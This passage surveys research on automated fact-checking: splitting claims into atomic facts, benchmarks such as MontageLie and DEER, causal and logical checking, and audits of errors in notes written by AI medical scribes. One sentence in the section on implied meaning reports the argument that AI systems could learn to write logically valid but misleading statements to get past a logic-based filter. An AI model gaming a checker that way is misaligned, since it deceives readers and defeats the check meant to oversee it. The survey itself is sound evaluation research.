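| Coverage: the claims leave nothing out | The Prime Minister announced a lockdown and curfew due to rising COVID-19 cases. | One claim about a nationwide curfew and one about the reason for it. | Nobody checks the lockdown. |
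| Verifiability: evidence could settle the claim | The council wisely cut the fare to $2. | "The fare cut was wise." | No document can settle this. |

The first three examples come from Tran and colleagues, and the last is invented. The curfew example comes from Akhter and colleagues' instructions to annotators, where it illustrates how to label evidence. Both of its sub-claims are true, but neither mentions the lockdown. The split is also unfaithful, because the original sentence doesn't say the curfew was nationwide.

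A split can pass automatic tests and still lose a causal link, as in the Reddit example from the first section. Tran and colleagues split "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into one claim about the crash and one about the website. The two claims get full marks for atomicity and for keeping every name, date and number, but they omit that the crash caused the outage.

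In their measurements, Qwen3-8B split 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and kept nearly all names, dates and numbers, but 6.6% of the resulting claims still contained more than one statement. On 1,000 news items, it kept only about 83% of these details, or 88% after repairs. However, in about 4% of cases on one test set, asking the model to repair its own work led it to rejoin statements it had already separated.

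**How much context to keep** is a separate problem, because added context can itself be wrong. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argue in *Molecular Facts* that fully atomic facts are often too small to interpret. They want each claim to carry just enough context to stand alone. In the night bus report, adding "after the council cut the fare on 1 March" to the claim about boardings would help identify the period, but a wrong date for the fare cut could then make a correct boardings figure look false.

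Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson built alongside their criteria for good claims, sometimes extracts no claim from a sentence when the context is unclear. A language model selects sentences that contain something verifiable, uses the surrounding text to resolve ambiguities, and then splits them into claims. If a report said that boardings rose "after the change", which could mean either the fare cut or a new timetable, Claimify should leave the sentence out. This avoids checking a claim that the writer never made, but readers need to know that the sentence went unchecked.

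### Where checking errors arise

An automatic checker can still make many errors even when claims are split perfectly. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through an automatic checker. The claims came from two datasets based on Wikipedia and from AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. The checker searches for passages, keeps up to eight, and uses a small Qwen model to give a verdict. Fixed rules then check the verdict and can replace it with "not enough information".

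The researchers ran the checker on small collections that held only the evidence annotators had used, and again on full collections, including 5.4 million Wikipedia pages. The table counts errors on claims that have annotated evidence.

| What went wrong | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The collection lacked some of the evidence | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed evidence in the collection | 0 | 28 |
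| The selection step dropped evidence | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong verdict although all the evidence arrived | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the small collections, where the evidence was easy to find, about 90% of these errors occurred after the model had received it. With the full collections, about three-quarters involved missing evidence. The two columns aren't fully comparable, because the researchers could check only whether searches of AVeriTeC's full collections reached the right web pages, not whether they found the right passages. A page that annotators never cited might also have been enough to settle a claim. On Wikipedia claims whose correct label was "not enough information", the checker made 16 further errors with the small collections and 51 with the full ones. It labeled nearly all of those 51 claims as supported or refuted.

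The rules meant to prevent errors of judgement caused some of them. Of the 24 verdicts the rules changed with the small collections, ten went from right to wrong, five went from wrong to right, and nine were wrong both before and after. The most damaging rule requires claims about what somebody said to be backed by evidence of who said it and when. It was triggered by a claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", because it treated "states" as a verb.

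In another case, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model's reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported". A rule detected the contradiction, but could only change the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

Pavlíček and colleagues had the model judge each claim whole, so they did not count splitting errors. They also tested two search methods that break a claim into questions, one of which planned up to three questions and ran a search for each. In the full collections, this method completed the evidence for five Wikipedia claims and lost complete evidence for two, and accuracy rose by at most one point on any dataset. These results give little support to the idea that splitting claims helps search, although some of the claims, such as one that a *Planet of the Apes* film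 is a horror film, cannot be split.

The other method planned up to four linked questions and put each answer into the next question. With the small collections, it lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 points and needed eight to ten model calls per claim. Part of that loss comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted a claim as an error if the model produced an invalid plan or answer along the way, even though the model still gave a verdict.

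## MontageLie: true statements arranged into a false account

A story can be false even if everything in it happened. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Amy, who broke up with her partner Mike after he was violent towards her, and later went out with John. If a summary puts the outing before the violence, readers will probably assume that the outing provoked Mike, and some will blame Amy. Each statement is still true, so a checker that looks them up one at a time will find no error.

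Zheng and colleagues call false accounts made from true statements "montage-style lies", after the film technique of rearranging real scenes to give them a new meaning. Their MontageLie benchmark tests whether automatic checkers detect these lies.

### How to make a false story from true events

Each item in MontageLie starts with a long text and an accurate summary of it. About half of the texts are literary works and the rest are transcripts of TV series. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, splits the summary into a list of events in the order in which they happened. A program then shuffles the list by a set amount:

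ShuffleD = Inv / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Here n is the number of events, and Inv is the number of inversions, meaning pairs of events that are now in the wrong order. The formula divides this by the total number of pairs, so 0 means the original order and 1 means a complete reversal. Suppose a story loosely based on Amy's has four events:

1. Mike hits Amy.
2. Amy leaves Mike.
3. Amy goes out with John.
4. Mike moves to another town.

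Four events make six pairs. In the order 3, 1, 2, 4, the outing (event 3) comes before two events it should follow, so two of the six pairs are reversed and ShuffleD is 2/6, or 0.33. MontageLie has four levels of difficulty based on ShuffleD: easy (0.80 to 0.90), medium (0.55 to 0.65), hard (0.30 to 0.40) and extreme (0.05 to 0.15). This example would count as hard. Less shuffling makes a lie harder to spot because the story stays closer to the truth.

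GPT-4o-mini then turned the shuffled events into a fluent story. It often failed to keep the new order when given the whole list at once, so the researchers gave it one event at a time and told it that each new event happened after everything already written. The resulting stories are false because they present the shuffled order as the real one. An accurate account could also mention the outing first, as long as it made clear that the violence came earlier. The researchers also had the model retell every text, true or false, in a different narrative style, such as with flashbacks, without changing its meaning.

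The benchmark has 1,303 items. Each contains the source text, the accurate summary, four false versions and a retelling of all five. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260.

Two people, one of them an author of the paper, checked the quality of 50 items. They judged that, depending on the difficulty level, 96 to 100% of the false versions changed the meaning, 98 to 100% kept the events intact, and 94 to 98% read smoothly. They compared judgements on only five items, so these figures rest mostly on one person's opinion of each text.

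### What the checkers scored

Zheng and colleagues report AUC-ROC, the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen true summary higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect checker gets 100, and random guessing gets 50.

| Checker | What it judges | Easy | Extreme | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole summary | 65.80 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
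| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| ROUGE-2 | Overlap of word pairs | 54.57 | 54.63 | 54.71 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic facts | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |

FActScore did no better than chance. The same model detected the lies better when it read the whole summary, but its score of 64 is still poor. AlignScore, which checks one sentence at a time, scored between the two. The researchers think this is because a sentence is larger than an atomic fact and can contain two events and their order. However, AlignScore was only about two points ahead of ROUGE-2, which only measures how many word pairs two texts share.

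The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may be much better at judging a whole summary. A stronger model wouldn't fix FActScore, though, because the problem is in its formula.

### Why the order can't change the score

Let s(1) be 1 if the source supports the first event in Amy's story and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the others. FActScore is the share of supported facts, so the true story scores

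(s(1) + s(2) + s(3) + s(4)) / 4

and the false one scores

(s(3) + s(1) + s(2) + s(4)) / 4

Any two texts that split into the same facts get the same score, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A perfect verifier would give both versions of Amy's story 100%, and its AUC-ROC would be exactly 50. If FActScore's AUC-ROC is slightly above or below 50 in practice, the model is probably splitting or judging the two texts inconsistently.

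The other scores based on separate verdicts have the same limitation. F1@K adds a target number of supported claims, but reordering the claims doesn't change how many are supported. VetScore weights each claim by the harm it could do, and that weight doesn't depend on where the claim appears. Even a rule that rejects a text if any claim fails would accept the false story, since none of its claims fails.

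The order of events can affect the score only if a claim states it. A verifier could reject "Mike hit Amy after she went out with John", but that sentence contains more than one piece of information, so a splitter would normally divide it into separate claims. A checker therefore needs either larger claims or a separate test of how the claims relate to each other.

### DoveScore: checking the order as well

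Zheng and colleagues propose a separate test, which they call DoveScore. A model first sorts the facts in a summary into events, which happen in some order, and descriptions, such as "Octopuses have three hearts". It checks each fact against the source. Then it puts the supported events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the summary, and compares the two orders. The score is

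DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

S_E is the share of events that the source supports, S_D is the share of descriptions it supports, and α is the share of all facts that are events. S_EO is 1 − ShuffleD, so it falls as the two orders differ more.

Suppose the shuffled story about Amy also contains one true description, that she is a nurse. Four of the five facts are events, so α is 0.8. All five facts are true, and S_EO is 0.67. DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.73, while FActScore is 1.

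With GPT-4o-mini, DoveScore averaged 65.25 on MontageLie, 14.8 points above FActScore but only one point above asking the same model to judge the whole summary. At the extreme level it scored 57.87, slightly less than either GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-32B scored when reading the whole text. A perfect sorter would lower S_EO by only 0.05 to 0.15 at that level, so a few sorting mistakes could easily hide the difference.

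These results are weaker than they look, because DoveScore measures disorder with the same formula that the researchers used to create the lies. Real misleading texts may not follow that formula. The formula also treats all inversions alike, even though swapping a provocation and a response can reverse the blame and many swaps of unrelated events are harmless. MontageLie consists of machine-written summaries of fiction in English, which are quite different from research reports.

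DoveScore also wouldn't help with the night bus report. The council cut the fare before boardings rose, so the events are in the right order, but it is uncertain whether the fare cut caused the rise.

*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a method that compares such connections directly. The method looks in both the claim and the evidence for relations between events, such as one event causing, enabling or preventing another. The evidence supports the claim if similar events have the same relation in both. If one event prevents a second, and the second would have prevented a third, the method treats the first as a cause of the third. But the method works only if the evidence contains a relation to compare, and the council minutes and the counter log contain no explanation of the rise.

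### Two people with one name

True facts can also add up to a false account when they are about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley, written by the model Llama-2-13b-chat, that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer who was born in 1936 and a man known for American football who died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every fact in the biography, so its FActScore is 100%, even though the man it describes never existed.

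Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave each model five retrieved passages, often about more than one of these people, and asked for a biography. They scored the biographies with D-FActScore, a modified version of FActScore that first groups the facts an uninformed reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group against that page only. If a checker matched the Hanley biography to the swimmer's page, the date of death would fail the check.

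Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The change reversed the order of Llama and Tulu. Llama tended to copy sentences from the retrieved passages, which kept each fact accurate, but it was worse at distinguishing between the people. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did, but it missed a lot of the confusion between people. It put the gap between Llama's two scores at 8.9 points, compared with 16.4 for the annotators.

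These models are old, and newer ones may confuse people less often, but the example is still relevant to anyone checking a report by its links. A reader who opens the links for Hanley's birth and death will find that both pages support the text, and will catch the mistake only by noticing that the pages are about different men.

D-FActScore checks only this kind of connection. Chiang and Lee acknowledge this with a deliberately absurd claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but neither FActScore nor D-FActScore tests the causal link between them.

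### Correct observations, wrong interpretation

A report is more likely to draw a conclusion that goes slightly beyond its correct observations than to contain anything as silly as the Mount Fuji sentence. For example, it might accurately give the 20% rise on one night bus and then conclude that night travel across the city grew by 20%.

*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models catch this kind of error. The researchers started with true claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. For each claim, GPT-5-mini built a graph with three layers: five observations taken directly from the evidence, three statements that each combine at least two observations, and three interpretations that each combine at least two of those statements. One of the combined statements or interpretations was then corrupted, for example by widening its scope, and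 a new claim was written to match, while the observations stayed true. The paper calls these new claims "compositionally infeasible claims".

The table shows how often four of the eight commercial models correctly rejected false claims. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary false claims, which typically contain a wrong number or a reversed trend, and the second is for the compositionally infeasible ones.

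| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% → 88.7% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 92.5% → 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% → 86.2% | 92.5% → 89.5% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
| GPT-o4-mini | 91.1% → 76.8% | 88.0% → 77.0% | 87.8% → 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% → 73.9% | 89.0% → 74.0% | 87.3% → 60.6% |

All eight models did worse on the compositionally infeasible claims in all three areas, by 5.4 to 14.2 points on clinical trials, 2.0 to 15.0 on tables and 4.8 to 26.7 on charts. The smallest drops could be chance, since the researchers put the sampling error at about 3 points. One author alone decided which generated claims were clearly false, so some labels may be debatable.

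The models with small drops weren't necessarily better at reasoning, because a model that rejects nearly half of all true claims will also reject many false ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 55.9% and 52.6% of the true claims about charts, compared with 75.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the models parts of the graph along with the evidence. With the list of separate observations, accuracy was flat on clinical trials, rose slightly on tables and fell on charts. Adding the statements that combine observations helped. When the models were also given the correct interpretations, they were nearly perfect on clinical trials and tables, but they then only had to detect that the claim disagreed with the answer they had been given.

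This suggests that a list of small verified claims isn't enough to judge a conclusion. The models could be given the relevant facts and still not detect that the conclusion didn't follow. When Gemini 3.0 Flash was told to list every sub-claim and reject the claim unless the evidence supported all of them, it rejected more false claims, but also more true ones. Training a small Qwen model on such examples had a similar effect.

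### What a sentence implies

A text can also mislead through a conclusion it never states. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) survey 121 works relevant to using logic and other formal methods for fact-checking. A formal proof can show that a claim follows from true premises, but they accept that the claim may still mislead, because readers often infer more than the words strictly mean. They add that splitting a claim can lose what it implies, and they found no criterion in these works for when splitting preserves the claim's truth.

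The point about misleading claims comes from *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026). Suppose a checker's only information is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. Each statement in the left-hand column follows from this in standard logic.

| Statement that follows | What readers tend to infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%. | Tariffs for other countries may go up. |
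| If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%. | If interest rates do decrease, the tariffs won't go up. |
| It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%. | They may not go up. |

The middle example looks strange because formal logic counts "if P, then Q" as true whenever Q is true, even if P has nothing to do with it. Hardly anyone would write these sentences, but Chan and colleagues argue that AI systems could learn to produce them to get past a logic-based filter. That seems possible, but their more ordinary example is more convincing. If someone writes that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her, readers will assume the fight came first and probably that it contributed to the decision. The sentence is misleading if he decided to leave before the fight.

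The problem is smaller for arithmetic. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against filed accounts with a logic solver. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. Such a system could work well for claims like C3, the calculation of the 20% rise.

Chan and colleagues suggest "claim expansion" for the harder cases. A language model lists the conclusions that readers are likely to draw from a claim, and a checker tests each one. The claim's score is the share of conclusions that pass. They haven't tested this method, and they expect the model to invent some irrelevant conclusions. As with FActScore, trivial items that pass could also keep the score high when an important one fails.

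### Could a report list its inferences as claims?

One reply is that a report could state each missing inference as a claim, which a checker could then test like any other. The night bus report already does this with C4, the claim that the fare cut caused the rise in boardings.

This helps because a checker can then mark C4 as unsupported and warn the council. But a checker that only looks for a matching passage could give a sound inference the same mark. Suppose the council had cut the fare on ten night lines chosen at random, kept it the same on ten others, and seen boardings rise only where the fare fell. C4 would then be much more convincing, but it might still not appear in any document.

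Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give a small example of this problem in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, where a specialised checker rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C because the document gave the temperature as 212°F. They also had GPT-4o-mini write out the reasoning needed for about 24,000 examples from nine widely used datasets. Finding a matching passage was by far the most common task and step-by-step checking was very rare, although one dataset required combining information in about half of its examples. They had dropped the roughly 21% of examples where the model's answer differed from the official label, which may have removed some of the hardest. Even so, a high score on these datasets is weak evidence that a checker could judge C4. Statements that combine findings were also the least accurate kind in reports by Kosmos, an AI scientist discussed below.

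To test C4 properly, a checker has to ask whether it follows from C1 and C3. REVEAL, a benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues (2024), gives each step in a chain of reasoning two labels, one for whether the evidence supports it and one for whether it is logically correct. More recently, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to separate facts from logic in *LOREFACT*, and argue that research on checking claims one by one has neglected the logic between them. With two labels, C2 could pass because the log supports it, C3 could pass because the arithmetic is right, and C4 could fail because C1 and C3 aren't enough to establish it. These separate results would be much more useful to the council than a single "unsupported" label.

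The report could add the step as another claim, "C1 and C3 are good evidence for C4", but that wouldn't avoid this judgement. The checker couldn't settle the new claim from the minutes or the log, and would still have to think about what else could have raised boardings.

The metro closure is one possible explanation, but the report omits it, so the checker would have to find it elsewhere. The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that even finding it might not be enough. Their models did better when they were given an explanation of how the facts fitted together. Here, that would mean explaining that the closure could also have sent passengers to the bus.

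The reply also fails if the report leaves the inference out. Suppose the report drops C4 and C5 and contains only this: "The council cut the fare from $3 to $2 on 1 March. By April, mean nightly boardings had risen by 20%." Its factual precision rises from 60% to 100%, but most readers will still conclude that the fare cut worked. A writer who wants a good score therefore has a reason to imply the conclusion instead of stating it, which makes the report harder to check. Claim expansion might recover the missing conclusion, but a graph of which claims depend on which can include only the inferences that someone has added to it.

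## Medical notes by AI scribes: what is left out or overstated

A text can also mislead by leaving something out or sounding too certain, and medical notes by AI scribes do both. A scribe records a consultation and drafts a note from the recording, which the doctor is meant to check before filing, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*.

Much depends on the clinician's review of the note. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, found that the documents agree most clearly on the clinician's duty to verify the note. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that regulators treat none of the 27 scribes in use as a medical device. Errors still get through. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*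 describes an AI tool that recorded a patient as having demyelination, a nerve condition linked to multiple sclerosis, when the scan summary said "null demyelination", meaning there was no sign of it.

### How the census counted errors

In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues published *One note in three*, a census of errors in 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from the same 142 consultations. The consultations were recordings with actors, simulated encounters and scenarios that the researchers wrote, so no real patients took part. None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

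Claude Opus 5 compared every note with its transcript twelve times. It looked for a different kind of error, such as a wrong dose, in each of eleven passes, and for any other errors in the twelfth. It found 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and a model from a different family, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then read the full note and transcript for each of those, with instructions to reject the candidate if there was any defensible reason to. A candidate counted as a verified error if both models kept it, or if they disagreed and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld it.

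The panel verified 618 candidate errors, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one. Different searches often found the same error, so the researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors, although a cruder grouping gives 352 to 529. Some errors were invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might not have had to guess. Without those, 24.8% of notes had a verified error. The census included no doctor-written notes for comparison, so it doesn't show whether scribes do worse than doctors.

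Two clinicians checked samples of the candidate errors without knowing the panel's verdicts. One, a co-author, upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and the other, who had no part in the study, upheld all 12 that she saw. But the clinicians also judged as errors all 13 candidates in the samples that the panel had rated important but rejected, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Either the panel was much stricter than they were, or they tended to accept whatever they were shown. The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject because they build evaluation tools, though they have released their prompts and the verified findings.

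### What the panel confirmed

The share of candidates that the panel confirmed varied a lot by kind of error.

| Kind of error | Candidates | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 10.7% |
| Patient's account written up as an examination | 225 | 8.0% |
| Missing fact | 1,284 | 6.1% |
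| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |
| All kinds, including four not shown | 5,898 | 10.5% |

A model only has to compare two numbers to confirm a wrong dose. For the three kinds of error with the lowest rates, it has to judge what the note should contain, where that content belongs or how certain the note should sound.

The two model families agreed on 86.2% of candidates. That sounds high, but two reviewers who reject nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

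κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The paper's counts imply that Claude kept about 9.4% of candidates and GPT-5.5 about 18.7%. Choosing at random at those rates, both would reject about 73.7% of candidates and both would keep about 1.8%, so p_e is about 0.75. Kappa is then about 0.11 / 0.25, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is usually considered moderate. By the same counts, both models kept only about a third of the candidates that at least one of them kept.

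The share of notes found to contain errors depends on which model checks them. In a sample of 115 notes, Claude alone found errors in 27.8% and GPT-5.5 alone in 54.8%.

### Did the search flag too much, or did the panel reject too much?

The search for omissions flagged 1,284 facts as missing, but the panel confirmed only 78. The search may have flagged many trivial gaps, or the panel may have been unable to confirm errors that need judgement.

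Some evidence suggests that the search flagged too much. GPT-5.5 re-read 40 of the rejected omissions and classed 26 as immaterial or unnecessary in that kind of note. GPT-5.5 was also on the panel, so it was partly reviewing its own decisions. However, the physician author reviewed ten of the 40, felt able to judge eight, and found none that the panel had wrongly rejected. The panel also confirmed 15.3% of the omissions it rated highly important, about the same as the 15.7% for highly important candidates of all kinds.

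An experiment with the panel's instruction suggests that the panel rejected too much. Fox and colleagues gave Claude 1,295 of the candidates again, with the same notes and transcripts, but told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It confirmed 79.0% of them, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction. For text under the wrong heading, it confirmed 88.5%, compared with the panel's 4.3%. So the model could recognise these problems, but the panel's instruction was to accept any defence, and a judgement call can nearly always be defended somehow.

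The strict instruction explains most of the low rate for misplaced text. For omissions, both explanations probably apply. Many of the missing facts were minor, but ten of the 40 re-read omissions had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who checks only the relevant section, such as "Allergies", could still miss it. The 6.1% is therefore a poor measure of how often scribes leave things out. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors in the census, but Fox and colleagues compare this with three earlier audits by human reviewers, in which omissions made up 54 to 86% of errors.

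### Claims that sound too certain

Errors with a low confirmation rate can still be harmful. One note recorded a heart tracing (ECG) as done when the patient still had to book it, and another recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. The census has two groups of errors like these. Of their 46 verified findings, 44 were graded critical, meaning that they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety.

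A claim checker may catch an overstatement, because the claim is in the text. But splitting a note into atomic claims can remove what makes it overstated. Two of the scribes documented physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, including one that described a rash. If the splitter produces "The patient has a rash", the patient's description over the phone supports it. The false part is the heading, which implies that a doctor saw the rash. A verifier can reject the claim only if it is written as "The doctor observed a rash on examination".

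An evidence link to a short passage can hide the same kind of error. In one consultation the doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied. A link to the sentence that first mentions the splint would seem to support the note, so the reader also needs to see the next sentence.

### VeriFact: checking a summary against the patient's record

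*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks what hospital summaries state against the patient's record, and does this well. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B summarize each hospital stay from 100 patients' records. The system splits each summary and the patient's record into propositions, which can be whole sentences or atomic claims. For each proposition in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 related facts from the record, and Llama labels the proposition "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

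One summary stated that a patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". VeriFact marked this as not supported because the record showed that doctors had intubated him for a procedure. It could catch the wrong reason because the splitter had kept "due to" in the claim. Another sentence listed several tests and several results together, and from it the splitter produced the nonsensical claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no sign of an infection around the eye.

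Three clinicians labelled each proposition, and the majority decided the correct label.

| AI-written summaries | Atomic claims | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFact's best agreement with the majority label | 88.8% | 92.7% |
| Clinicians' agreement with each other | 88.5% | 84.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at checking claims than the average clinician. But the comparison favours VeriFact, because it was compared with the clinicians' majority vote, while clinicians were compared with one another. A majority vote removes individual slips, so it is easier to agree with. Most propositions in these summaries were also supported, so even a checker that rarely labelled one "not supported" would score well. When at least one clinician had labelled an atomic claim "not supported", agreement among the clinicians was only 34%. This is necessarily lower than their overall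 agreement, because it excludes every claim that all three accepted, but it shows how hard the disputed cases are.

The results don't show whether it is better to check sentences or atomic claims. VeriFact agreed with the majority of clinicians more often on sentences, but 50 retrieved sentences contain much more of the record than 50 atomic facts. Clinicians agreed with each other more often on atomic claims.

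The figures above come from the preprint. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 propositions rather than the original 13,290. The best agreement of 93.2% quoted in the census comes from the journal version.

VeriFact treats the patient's record as true, so an old error in it can make a false statement look supported. It also doesn't check for omissions. The median AI-written summary was 164 words long, compared with 334 for those by the patients' doctors. Some of that difference is legitimate because the doctors had more information to draw on, but VeriFact's score doesn't show how much.

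### Why finding an omission takes a second list

A checker that starts from the claims in a text can't detect omissions, because there is no claim to look up for a missing fact. Detecting omissions requires a list, drawn from the source, of what the text should contain. Checking each item on that list against the text measures recall rather than precision.

The night bus report shows the difference. Its five claims don't mention revenue, so no amount of checking them will reveal that revenue fell. A second list drawn from the council minutes and the counter log could look like this:

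| Fact drawn from the sources | In the report? |
|---|---|
| The fare fell from $3 to $2 on 1 March. | Yes (C1) |
| Mean nightly boardings rose from 400 to 480. | Yes (C2) |
| Nightly fare revenue fell from $1,200 to $960. | No |

Revenue is in neither document, so someone still has to think of it and calculate it from the fares and the boardings. The list also can't include the metro closure, which is in neither source.

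Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) drew their lists from transcripts of the consultations rather than from doctors' own notes, because such notes can leave out facts or overstate them. In a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, they had AI models compare 98 reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way. Missing facts were the most common problem in one collection, and some notes were too certain. For example, one turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis.

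### How well a second list works

The researchers tested the idea on 293 notes from which they had removed a known fact, 202 notes in which they had added or altered one, and 112 intact notes. A GPT model first judged whole notes against the transcript, using eight versions of the instructions. The researchers measured how often it scored a flawed note below the intact version. Chance would give 0.5. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for notes with added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for notes with missing ones.

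In the alternative method, a model listed the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. A second step removed weak items and graded the rest by importance, and a third checked whether each fact was in the note. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. Using a single long prompt to have the model list the facts and then check them caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, but this produced only a score and didn't identify the missing fact.

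Checking the facts in a note one by one improved accuracy. On a smaller set of notes, the model scored 0.57 when it judged the whole note. Giving it a list of facts raised the score to 0.63, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Giving the whole-note judge more room to reason raised its score only to 0.67. The researchers had built their test notes from similar lists, which could favour the method. However, a simpler checker did about equally well with different prompts and a list from a different model.

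**The separate verdicts on each fact are useful only if nobody averages them.** Intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. One missing allergy hardly changes a percentage based on 38 facts, so a rule about critical facts detects omissions much better than an average score.

Such a rule depends on someone deciding which facts are critical. When the researchers extended it to less important facts, it flagged 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also 35.7% of the intact ones, because good notes leave out minor details. Models agreed more closely about importance when they had written criteria. Two models grading the same facts without criteria had an agreement (kappa) of only 0.18, while a different pair with criteria had 0.66.

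Both methods did poorly when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. In 57 of the test notes, another passage stated the fact in full, usually under a different heading. The rule about critical facts caught none of these omissions, and the single prompt caught four. A check for whether a fact is present passes if the fact appears anywhere in the note, so the list would also have to specify where each fact belongs.

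The source also has to be available when someone draws up the list. Maxim Topaz, a nursing researcher at Columbia University, said in TechTarget's *AI scribes may miss critical SDOH data* that most scribe systems discard the audio and transcript soon after producing the note.

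## Deep research reports audited claim by claim

A medical note can be checked against one transcript, but a deep research report may cite dozens of web pages. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 37.5% of the claims that rested on an outside source in the reports it examined had no citation of their own, because the citation was in an earlier sentence or section. A checker that reads only sentences with citations would miss all of these claims.

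DEER is a set of 50 report-writing tasks in 13 subjects, with a two-part scoring method. In one part, a language model grades each report's argument, structure and style against 101 fixed criteria, using experts' notes on what the report should cover. The other part audits the report's claims.

### How DEER recovers a missing citation

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives the whole report but extracts atomic claims from 20 sentences at a time and assigns each claim a type.

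| Type | Kind of claim | Checked? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has a citation in its own sentence | Yes |
| B | Relies on a citation elsewhere in the same section | Yes |
| C | Relies on a citation in an earlier section | Yes |
| D | Summarises or introduces part of the report | No |
| E | Needs no citation, such as common knowledge | No |
| F | Needs a source but has none | No |

For types B and C, the model also names the earlier sentence that the claim depends on, and the claim inherits that sentence's citations. Han and colleagues call this back-tracking. In symbols, the sources to check for sentence s are

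V(s) = C(s) ∪ the citations of every sentence in R(s)

where C(s) is the sentence's own citations and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences it depends on.

The checker then downloads each page, cuts it into pieces of about 1,000 tokens (several hundred words), keeps the two most relevant pieces and asks the model whether they support the claim. If the checker guessed wrong about an inherited citation, a sound claim can fail, and the report loses marks for the checker's mistake. A wrong guess shouldn't make a false claim pass, because the page still has to support the claim.

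Suppose an agent writes this invented paragraph about the night bus.

| Sentence | Own citation | Type | Checked against | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
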